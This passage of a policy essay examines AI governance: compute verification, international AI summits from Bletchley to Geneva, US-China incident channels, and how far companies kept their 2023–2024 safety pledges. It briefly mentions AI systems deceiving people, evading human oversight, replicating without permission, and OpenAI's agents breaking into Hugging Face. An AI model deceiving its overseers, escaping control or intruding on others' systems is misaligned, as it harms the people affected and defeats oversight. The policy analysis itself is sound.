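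None of this shows what the chips are doing. Nvidia's H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 of them for 100 days. A company with a million such chips could use 3% of them for the run while the rest served customers, and the difference would not show up in satellite images.

Company documents help outsiders a little in judging whether a developer has slowed down. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches commentary on Anthropic's six-week delay, still accepts that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors. It did so in the October prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. The prospectus also included a disclaimer, which thezvi quoted, that Amodei's call for pacing "does not describe our own model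 development or release timelines". Investors and rivals therefore read rather different accounts of how firmly Anthropic had committed itself.

An evaluator inside a company can check much more. With the pretrained model and a secret test text, the evaluator can routinely measure the model's loss, and outside evaluators already run capability tests. Establishing that the company has no other model is much harder. Anthropic's new charts include three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November, and the November one is well ahead of Fable 5.2. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased model. Competitors know how good these models are because the two companies chose to publish the numbers. To rule out a hidden model, an evaluator would need complete records of what ran on the company's chips, including any it rents, and employees who would speak up if the records had gaps.

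In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to make such records hard to fake. Chips would save occasional snapshots of a model during training. The company would hand over a full account of the run, and an inspector would repeat short stretches of it to check that they led from one snapshot to the next. This requires changes to the chips and a way for the inspector to repeat the work without learning the company's secrets.

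In 2025 Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND reviewed six approaches to verifying agreements between states. Some rely on security features inside chips or on monitoring devices attached to them. Others rely on people, as whistleblower programmes do. The researchers concluded that states could eventually combine these approaches to check compliance with confidence, but that engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies. American companies could start with the approaches that rely on people, since these need no new hardware, but a determined cheat could defeat them most easily, by keeping a project to a few loyal staff.

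### What more urgency would change

Competition law is the obstacle that alarm about AI could remove fastest, because Congress can pass an exemption quickly when it wants to. But members of Congress would have to be alarmed, not just the companies.

A company that fears a catastrophe would be more willing to accept an imperfect measure, even if the resulting limit sometimes stopped a harmless model. That fear gives it no reason to accept a limit that lets a dangerous model through, and it doesn't help anyone design a better test.

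Fear of a catastrophe can partly substitute for verification, because the more a company fears one, the less sure it has to be that its rival will keep to a limit. A frightened company may also admit inspectors it would previously have refused. But new monitoring hardware takes years to design, manufacture and install. If companies order it only once they are frightened, they will at first have to rely on what inspectors can learn from records and interviews.

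## What governments have agreed with one another

Some of the obstacles that stop companies from agreeing on a limit would disappear if governments set the limit. Competition law doesn't forbid a limit that a legislature imposes, and a treaty could cover Chinese developers as well as American ones. Governments have met about AI every year since 2023 and have signed several texts, but none of the texts restricts how capable a model can be or how fast developers can improve it.

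### From Bletchley to Seoul

At Bletchley Park in November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Their promises were weaker than their warning. In the UK Government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they resolved to identify the risks they all worried about, build their own policies in response and support a network of safety researchers. Each country could classify risks according to its own circumstances. The only promise with a date was to meet again in 2024, which they did.

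At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a general declaration, and a day later ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a more detailed statement, according to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The ministers singled out two kinds of capability that could pose severe risks: helping terrorists or other non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and evading human oversight, for example by deceiving people or replicating without permission. They planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the next summit, in France.

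The companies' Seoul pledge let each company choose its own thresholds, so a threshold set by governments would have given everyone the same standard for judging the companies. The UK Government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced that the nations had committed to work on shared thresholds. But the ministers had written only that they planned to do it, so a government could miss the date without strictly breaking its word.

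Chinese officials attended the ministerial meetings but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Brazil and Ireland, which had joined at Bletchley, also did not join. The remaining governments went a little further than Bletchley had. This is consistent with the idea that a joint text can only go as far as its least willing party, but one case isn't enough to show that China had been holding the others back.

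### The thresholds nobody set

Governments never set the thresholds. Ahead of the French summit, the Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* was still urging them to agree that international thresholds were needed. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) found that nobody had published a single authoritative, universally accepted set. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (September 2026) described existing thresholds as largely qualitative. A threshold such as "meaningful uplift" to someone making a biological weapon identifies the right danger but doesn't specify how much help is too much.

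Part of the reason is technical. Anthropic could not tell from its own tests whether its models had become dangerous in biology, and governments had less evidence. But the ministers had aimed only for proposals and could have put forward rough ones. A bigger reason is probably that the summits changed subject before the proposals were due. By the tests used here, the Seoul plan passes on its text because nobody weakened it, but it fails on conduct, and it never got far enough to require anyone to give anything up.

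National rules have since introduced numerical thresholds. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article carried by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, points to South Korean and Chinese rules and a draft American law that all single out models trained with roughly 10²⁶ operations. These thresholds identify which models deserve extra scrutiny but don't set a level of risk at which a developer has to stop.

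### Paris, New Delhi and Geneva

France renamed its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the change as an unexpected turn in the summit series. The summit's focus on opportunity rather than the risks of frontier models disappointed some civil society groups, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused to sign. Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation, while the British government thought the text did too little on national security and gave too little practical detail on global governance.

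In New Delhi a year later, the United States and China both signed the declaration, along with more than 80 other governments and organisations, but it relied on voluntary measures led by industry. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) described it as the first international AI forum to bring together all 193 member states. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

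| Meeting | Participation | United States and China | Most specific promise on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Both joined | Meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Only the US joined | Aim to propose risk thresholds before Paris |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | Only China joined | Nothing as specific as Seoul |
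| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 signatories | Both joined | Voluntary measures led by industry |
| Geneva, July 2026 | 193 UN members | Both took part | Meet again in May 2027 |

More governments joined as the promises became less specific. Most of those that joined later had never wanted safety to come first, so the vaguer promises are not good evidence that governments became less committed to it. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Tanner and colleagues reported that governments were the only group to rank building up countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A country with no frontier developer has no frontier development to slow down, and it may worry more about getting access to the technology.

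The Geneva meeting also received the first report of a 40-member UN scientific panel, which warned that by the time evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. But the panel's leaders declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

The two leading powers, the United States and China, were gathering partners separately. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed and hopes to host in Shanghai. The EU, which has the most demanding AI law, postponed that law's rules for high-risk uses by 16 months.

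### What Washington and Beijing want

Neither government wants a slowdown. Trump ruled one out in September, and in Shenzhen in November he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of a technology he called "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent argued, Reuters reported, that American laboratories had to stay ahead because their lead was the best protection against dangerous Chinese models. Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

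Chinese state media saw a "Cold War playbook" in the American approach. That charge suits Beijing, but a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that accepting Amodei's plan would mean staying in second place, since it puts agreement among democracies first and rules out letting China catch up. China's latest five-year plan calls for the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

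It is less clear what Beijing would accept instead. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at a leading Beijing university, complained that the Americans were proposing much of the agenda for talks because China had not publicly set out its own.

The United States and China agree on a few narrow points. Both want to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists, and both say that people should control nuclear weapons and major military operations. Each also wants the other to tell it when an AI system causes a dangerous incident. Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. These commitments are shallow because each government wants most of these things whatever the other does.

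### Direct talks, from Geneva to Shenzhen

In November 2023, the United States and China agreed to hold formal talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva the following May. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes the meeting as a mismatch, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. The clearest agreement of that period came in November 2024, when the two presidents affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

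The talks then lapsed. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), an American who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue them recalled that its members had not seemed particularly interested. By May 2026, alarm in Washington and Beijing about the AI model Mythos had changed the administration's mind and prompted quiet discussions about an emergency channel. Trump was about to visit China, so officials also needed something for the presidents to announce. Beijing soon confirmed that a formal dialogue would follow, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026).

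On 20 September Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. The Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Days later the two presidents agreed to set up a channel for incidents and a dialogue, with the next exchange due by November.

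It is unclear whether the two governments kept that date. IANS's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took the promised exchange to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. If so, they kept it, but the meeting lasted one afternoon and also covered trade and many other subjects. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session by early December. Their armed forces have met more regularly. In November they held talks in Washington on crisis communications and in Shanghai on avoiding dangerous encounters, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

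VOA found no written statement from the meeting that mentions the Shenzhen understanding on military AI, so the public knows of it mainly from Bessent's television interview. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a report by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, that Xi hopes to keep AI "under human control", which is broader and vaguer than Bessent's version. If the two governments disagree about what they promised, they will have no shared text to consult.

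War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classifies the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals understand each other and avoid accidental conflict. They have no enforcement or verification and don't restrain either side's AI development.

They could still be useful. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid the way OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether it was under attack, and a call from Washington might help. The investor Stephen Wu pointed out that such a channel depends on what counts as an incident and who answers. It is unclear who would answer on the American side. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counted nine agencies and offices with some role in frontier AI, none clearly in charge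 of testing models or negotiating with China about them.

### Whether agreement has to wait for a crisis

In March 2026, before Mythos, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argued in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the British institute Chatham House, that rapid progress might be possible only after a disaster. They start from the interests of the two leading powers. The United States can regulate its companies at home, so a treaty offers it little. China cannot accept outside inspectors looking at its confidential models and training methods. Better-designed summits would change neither fact, but a crisis might, because it leaves less time to decide and makes it harder for opponents to block action. As precedents, they cite the international nuclear safety rules that followed the Chernobyl accident and the banking rules that followed the 2007–08 financial crisis.

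The events of the following months support part of this argument. American and Chinese officials had let their talks lapse, and they resumed them only after Mythos alarmed them. Mythos fell well short of a disaster, however, and neither it nor the Hugging Face break-in led them to accept any restraint. A larger shock might, but nobody can tell from the events of 2026, because the argument is about a crisis that has not happened.

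History is less encouraging than the two main examples suggest. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves treat the disjointed response to COVID-19 as a warning, and that was a disaster every government could see. An AI disaster could also be harder to trace to its cause than a reactor explosion. If governments suspected each other of causing it, they might end their talks instead of deepening them.

The paper recommends preparing draft agreements, back channels and stronger safety institutes now rather than waiting, because in its case studies crises led to better rules where institutions and expertise already existed. On this view, an early agreement that restrains nobody can still be worth having if it leaves behind people and procedures that a government can use later. The incident channel might qualify once it is staffed at both ends.

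### Leicht's argument about incentives and timing

In *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, an essay that appears to date from 2025, Leicht also expects governments to react to events, but he adds that earlier agreements fail because governments will keep changing their minds about what AI is. When a country that has thought of AI as a consumer product starts to see it as a threat to jobs or a source of military power, its trade-offs will change, and ministers will reopen whatever their officials had settled. His example is the EU's AI Act, which began as a technical law about products and nearly collapsed when AI became a political issue.

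Leicht also doubted that governments shared a sense of urgency about AI. A US plan from the end of the Biden presidency sorted other countries into three tiers for access to advanced chips. He thought a government that understood what was at stake would have fought hard over its tier, and few did.

The summits fit his argument about timing well. Ministers planned thresholds in May 2024, but by February 2025 a new host and a new American president had other priorities. Over two years, the subject of the US-China talks has also moved from nuclear weapons to terrorists, then incidents, then military decisions. These shifts are stronger evidence against broad agreements than against narrow ones, because a government can change its mind about jobs without reopening a deal on nuclear launches.

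Leicht's argument about incentives has held up less well. He wrote that the United States did not want other countries to do more about AI, and that a "wake-up call" was becoming less likely to change governments' minds as they grew used to progress. In September 2026, after a wake-up call earlier that year, American officials were asking China to share information about AI incidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more room to approve such talks. But Chan also thought an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", a point on which he and Leicht agree.

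Leicht's claim would be difficult to disprove because he contrasts agreements made before governments deploy powerful AI with agreements made in response to it, and almost anything signed after Mythos could count as a response. His prediction about the form of such agreements is easier to check. He expected heads of government to make narrow deals at short notice, and the September and November understandings look much like that.

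### The case for narrow technical steps now

In July, GCSP published a more hopeful argument that governments with very different political systems already worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and AI systems that their operators cannot control. On this account, governments are also turning to similar tools, which an international arrangement could coordinate through a shared compute threshold of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations, tests for dangerous capabilities before release, and a duty to report serious incidents within about 72 hours.

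The compute threshold is the weakest part. Anthropic's figures showed that a rule starting at 10²⁶ operations would miss some frontier models.

Countries can also have similar rules without having an agreement. A developer in California has to report certain incidents to the state, and a Chinese developer has to report to Chinese authorities, but neither government learns about the other's companies unless they share the reports. Either government can repeal its rules without breaking a promise to the other.

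Incident reporting has made more progress. Less than three months after the article appeared, the two presidents agreed to create a channel for it. They did not define what counts as an incident, but the article offers a definition they could use. It would cover the theft of a model, autonomous cyberattacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards, deception that gets past safety measures, and significant loss of control. The first real test of the channel would be whether a government reported either of the last two, since it would find them embarrassing to disclose to a rival.

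Both sides of this debate cite nuclear safety. The July article cites it as an industry that began with practical steps instead of waiting for treaties, while Wilkinson and colleagues use it to show that rules follow disasters. Both accounts are partly right. Engineers and regulators had developed national safety practices over decades, but governments agreed to notify one another of accidents only after Chernobyl. For AI, this would suggest doing the technical work now without expecting it to lead to a treaty by itself.

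### How long a treaty would take

In 2023 the researcher Oliver Guest tried to estimate when governments could agree on an AI treaty far deeper than anything they have discussed. It would ban large training runs that seemed likely to produce powerful but misaligned AI, let inspectors into data centres, and keep AI chips from countries that didn't join. Guest counted from a "risk awareness moment", the point after which concern about extreme risks is high enough, among the people who matter, to make extreme measures possible, though not inevitable. He thought the United States, its allies and China could negotiate the treaty about four years after such a moment, and gave a 70% chance that it would then take effect within six months.

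A follow-up forecast estimated a 44% chance that American policymakers had already reached their moment in 2023, and a slightly better than even chance that China's had. If the two were independent, the chance of both was about a quarter. The forecast also gave a 60% chance that a moment would come by 2026, perhaps through a warning shot or a major leap in capabilities. These figures are one person's judgement, based on little data, so the reasoning deserves more weight than the percentages.

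The warning shots and the leap in capabilities arrived roughly on time, but the expected political effect mostly did not, at least among those with the power to act. Some American legislators now want extreme measures. Representative Yassamin Ansari, quoted by VOA, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But any treaty would need Trump's signature, and he rejects even a slowdown. Company leaders came closer to a risk awareness moment in September than either government has.

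Optimistically assuming that the moment came in May 2026, when Mythos alarmed both governments, negotiators would finish in 2030 on Guest's estimate. If the treaty took effect six months later and inspectors needed another six months to begin work, the first inspection would take place in 2031. The follow-up forecast included a guess that frightened governments might negotiate in one or two years, which would bring the first inspection forward to 2028 or 2029. Even those dates fall after the period Amodei warned about in September, which was the next six to twelve months.

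Six months also looks optimistic for an agreement to take legal effect. Governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993, but it didn't take effect until April 1997. The United States and China, by contrast, took only about four months to get from reviving their talks to agreeing on an incident channel. They could move that fast because the channel required no inspections or concessions.

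A four-year negotiation would also have to continue under a new president, since Trump leaves office in January 2029. When the presidency last changed, the talks with China stopped for more than a year.

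## Whether the pledges of 2023 and 2024 were kept

The governments' texts from 2023 and 2024 contain few promises that anyone could check. The companies promised more, first in eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and then in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul in May 2024. Researchers have compared both sets of commitments with what the companies later published.

### Sixteen companies and thirty indicators

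Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. They looked for evidence in each company's own public documents up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, agreed on 76%, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

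The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, or four indicators out of 30. The averages for each commitment vary even more:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made audio and images so that people can recognise them | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' capabilities, limits and safety | 7 | 64% |
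| Research risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Share information about risks with governments and other companies | 4 | 53% |
| Red-team models, meaning attack them to find weaknesses | 3 | 35% |
| Use AI to help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. The study's headline average for protecting weights is 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero, but its detailed tables give 23%, with ten scoring zero. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets full marks in the tables but is counted as a zero in the headline figure. Protecting weights has the lowest average either way.

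The top score of 92% overstates how well the companies kept their pledges. Eight of the sixteen make no audio or image models but still got full marks on the part of the scoring that covers them, which added 13 percentage points to each one's total.

### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had done what the indicator describes. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may guard its weights closely without saying how, since a description of its defences could help a thief. Apple scored zero on protecting weights, but such a secretive company probably restricts which staff can copy an unreleased model.

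So the study shows only that outsiders can't tell whether ten or eleven companies left their models unprotected. Secrecy is only a partial excuse, though. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators on weights, so a company can evidently disclose something about its security.

Zeros on public reporting are much more serious, because the company promised to publish the missing document. All sixteen companies described what their models can do, which customers want to know anyway. Most also described their models' limitations, and all but Apple said what people should not use the models for. But only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI published safety evaluations that satisfied the researchers.

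Some of the other companies could argue that they had broken no promise. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, and the September version covered only models more powerful than the company's own best. Under a strict reading, the pledges required little of a company that never built such a model.

The scores can overstate what a company did as well as understate it. All sixteen companies got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because they belonged to a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements that gave the government access to unpublished information. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse. The 53% average is therefore a poor estimate of the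 share of promises the companies kept, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

### Why the first signatories scored higher

The companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The July group had slightly longer to publish documents, but both groups had more than 15 months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. Wang and colleagues think the gap is more likely due to the commitments suiting the first group's business better.

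Inflection's score supports the view that signing early did not itself make companies behave better. The other six companies in the July group were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, and they averaged 74%. Inflection signed at the same time but never joined the forum, and it scored 37%, level with the weakest companies in the September group. But it is only one company, and an unusual one, because Microsoft hired most of its staff in March 2024, which left few people to keep its promises.

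The wording also favoured the first group. The July text was plainly written for companies like OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Amazon, whose models it used as examples of the frontier. Two months later the White House asked for much the same from Salesforce and Palantir, whose main business is not training frontier models. A promise to protect model weights means little to a company that mostly uses other companies' models.

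The gap between the groups therefore seems to come more from which companies sign first than from any benefit of signing early. The gap is also not evidence against the view that early promises are weak, because all sixteen companies signed well before the alarm of 2026.

### The Seoul deadline

One of the Seoul commitments was much easier to check. The sixteen original signatories promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy of the text in a database of AI policies. Each framework was to contain the danger thresholds and the promise to stop that the 2026 accord left out, and to explain how the company would keep each risk below its threshold. Companies could change their approach later if they published their reasons.

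The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 reaffirmed most of what the White House had asked for in 2023, including red-teaming and protecting model weights. They were a more international group than the 2023 signatories, with Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Mistral from France and Zhipu from China. 01.AI, Magic, Minimax and Nvidia joined later.

In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four companies that had published a framework. Soon after the February deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, had eleven. Since then, only Nvidia has joined them:

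| Outcome | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published by about the deadline | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (draft only) |
| Published later | Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung |
| Had published nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Eleven out of twenty is a poor result for a promise to publish a document. The figure also overstates the pledge's effect, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had frameworks when they signed. Of the thirteen other original signatories, seven wrote one by about the deadline, if xAI's draft counts.

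The timing of the frameworks is better evidence that a pledge changed what companies did than anything in the White House study. The number of frameworks nearly tripled in the five months before the deadline and then almost stopped growing. Without the pledge, it would be hard to explain why companies as different as Cohere and Meta published when they did. Some may have been preparing for European rules, but the EU had not finished its code of practice, and California had not yet passed its law.

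Using a stricter standard, the watchdog group The Midas Project (2025) found within days of the deadline that most of the sixteen companies had not kept every part of the promise. It named Meta and xAI as well as Mistral. Meta had published a framework, but in the group's view the framework fell short of what it was meant to contain.

### The companies that published nothing

Technology Innovation Institute, 01.AI and Minimax are small enough that their silence may not matter much, and Inflection has largely stopped competing to build frontier models. The silence of Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) is harder to excuse. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that neither had published its framework by 3 June 2026, nearly sixteen months after the deadline. In October, Mistral previewed a model with a trillion parameters, its largest yet.

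Mistral came last of the nine companies in the index. It says the ranking penalises open-weight models, because the businesses that download them can build their own safety controls, according to AFP's *Mistral dernier d'un classement sur la gestion des risques IA*. That may be a fair complaint about some of the grades, but it doesn't explain why Mistral has not published a document it promised. Naver and Meta had also released open-weight models, and both published their documents.

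Mistral also says that it complies with the EU's AI Act. It has signed the EU's code of practice, which requires companies to give their frameworks to European officials, so it may have an unpublished framework. If so, regulators could know more than the count of missing frameworks suggests, but the customers, rivals and others whom the Seoul promise was meant to reassure would still know nothing about it.

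DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's leading developers, never signed and have not published a framework either. An index that counted only broken promises would therefore rate them above Mistral.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

A company could meet the deadline with a document that required very little of it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) tried to measure how much the twelve published frameworks require. The researchers worked at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. They drew 65 criteria from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power manage risk, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the company's decisions about them.

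For each criterion, a framework could score from 0%, if it didn't mention the subject, to 100%. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". One researcher scored the first three headings, another scored governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency across companies.

| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
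| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Amazon, Microsoft | 18% |
| Nvidia, xAI | 16% |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which may be one reason why it came third.

These scores measure the depth of the frameworks, not whether companies kept the Seoul promise. The criteria include an executive in charge of risk and an internal audit, neither of which appears by name in the Seoul text, so a company could do everything it promised at Seoul and still score badly. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that low scores may be natural for such a young field, whereas airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices.

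A fairer benchmark is what other AI companies have already written. A framework that combined the twelve frameworks' best provisions on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%. The gap is widest in governance, where the combined framework would score 75% and the median is 20%. Immature science can't excuse that gap, because appointing a risk officer or an auditor requires no scientific breakthrough and is routine in other industries.

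The pledges can also be measured against the Seoul text, which asked for thresholds and for a commitment to stop in extreme cases. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists nine frameworks that set capability thresholds, nine that state conditions for halting a release, and eight that state conditions for halting development. Only six of the twenty signatories had all three in their frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42. By June 2026 the first four had weakened or dropped their promises to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute.

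Every count of companies that published a framework includes Cohere, but METR found no capability thresholds in Cohere's framework and no conditions for halting anything. The framework deals mainly with malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code. Cohere left out the risk of a model acting or copying itself autonomously, on the grounds that research on the subject is immature.

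A company may also not follow its framework, however detailed it is. xAI released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without the accompanying safety document, although it had said it would share its test results. On tests of hacking ability, the model exceeded thresholds in xAI's draft framework. xAI left those thresholds out of the final version, which it published in August. Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks, so the episode did not directly lower xAI's score.

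That focus on wording also explains why Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind here, since Meta had described its approach more explicitly and Google DeepMind had left itself more discretion. AI Lab Watch, a project that looked at companies' wider safety practices, instead gave DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, though neither ranking establishes which company was safer.

### The case for voluntary pledges

Defenders of the pledges can point to how quickly companies made them. The first seven companies signed the White House commitments four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, long before any legislature could have passed a detailed law. The commitments also outlasted President Biden's executive order on AI, which his successor rescinded, though a new president has little reason to cancel promises that cost the government nothing and nobody enforces.

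The stronger argument for voluntary pledges is that they helped people learn what a good safety framework should contain. In 2023 nobody knew, and legislators writing a law then would have had to guess. The pledges let companies try different approaches, and outsiders can now compare twelve of them. When one company publishes detailed thresholds or hires an outside auditor, its rivals find it harder to call this impractical. The comparison has also helped legislators in California and the EU, who have built rules around the frameworks.

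Some defenders of the pledges never thought they would be enough. When the companies signed at Seoul, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitment as an important step but said, in a statement quoted by Tech Monitor, that it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures". On this view, the pledges were a first draft of regulation and should not be judged by whether they restrained anyone.

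Critics reply that the companies got credit for the pledges immediately. The White House set up no system to monitor the commitments and never defined what would satisfy them. A promise to work on "protecting children", for instance, could cover the images a model generates, the age of its users, or many other things. This let companies assess themselves generously. Salesforce cited its rewards for people who report security flaws as evidence that it had kept one commitment, but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

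Monitoring matters most when keeping a promise could hurt the company that made it. At the Bletchley summit in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the British government's AI safety institute test their models before release, which could delay a launch and expose secrets. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of the four had not provided this access by late April 2024. The public learned of this from journalists, not from the government or the companies.

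In July 2026, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* described the Future of Life Institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. The institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI, and its graders share many of its concerns, but the missing frameworks are a matter of record and don't depend on the grades.

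The pledges produced useful documents and gave legislators something to build on, as their defenders say, but the critics are right that almost nothing shows the pledges made a company act more cautiously. Companies could have fixed the worst of this problem with little effort. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, listing what they did about each part of it. Anthropic already keeps a page showing what it has done about its commitments.

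### What would show that a pledge changed behaviour

The White House study measured companies only once, about a year and a half after most of them had signed, so it can't show what they would have done without the pledge. OpenAI's score of 83% might be a result of the pledge, or OpenAI might have scored nearly as high before it signed.

A better study would compare signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, both before and after the pledge. Suppose, hypothetically, that signatories published safety tests for 30% of their new models before the pledge and 70% afterwards, while the other companies went from 20% to 50%. Signatories would probably have risen 30 points without the pledge, so it would account for about 10 points of their 40-point rise. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful when companies choose whether to sign.

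Researchers could still build part of the baseline by scoring the same companies as of June 2023, because the 30 indicators rely on public documents and many from before July 2023 survive in web archives. Finding a comparison group is harder, because nearly every large American developer signed. Apple offers a small test because it signed a year after the first group, but it scored only 13% five months after signing, so its score cannot have risen much.

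Public documents would also leave out the strongest evidence, which would be a case in which a company delayed a release, spent money or gave up a customer only because of the pledge. To find such cases, researchers would need internal records from the time, or interviews with the people who made the decision. They would also have to look for cases where the company went ahead despite the pledge, since a company will volunteer only the cases that make it look good.

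There is still time to record a baseline for the White House accord of September 2026. Before the first deadline on 31 December, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI could each say which outside audits they already commission and which internal safety teams they already have. Otherwise, if a company names an auditor in January, it may have hired that auditor years before the accord.

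## How companies weakened or withdrew their promises to pause

Publishing a safety framework demands little of a company, but stopping work on a model while rivals carry on could seriously harm its business. A promise to stop is therefore a better test of whether early commitments last. Anthropic made the clearest such promise, in September 2023. It keeps its old policies and a log of changes online, so anyone can see how the wording changed as the promise became more likely to harm its business.

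### The promise of 2023

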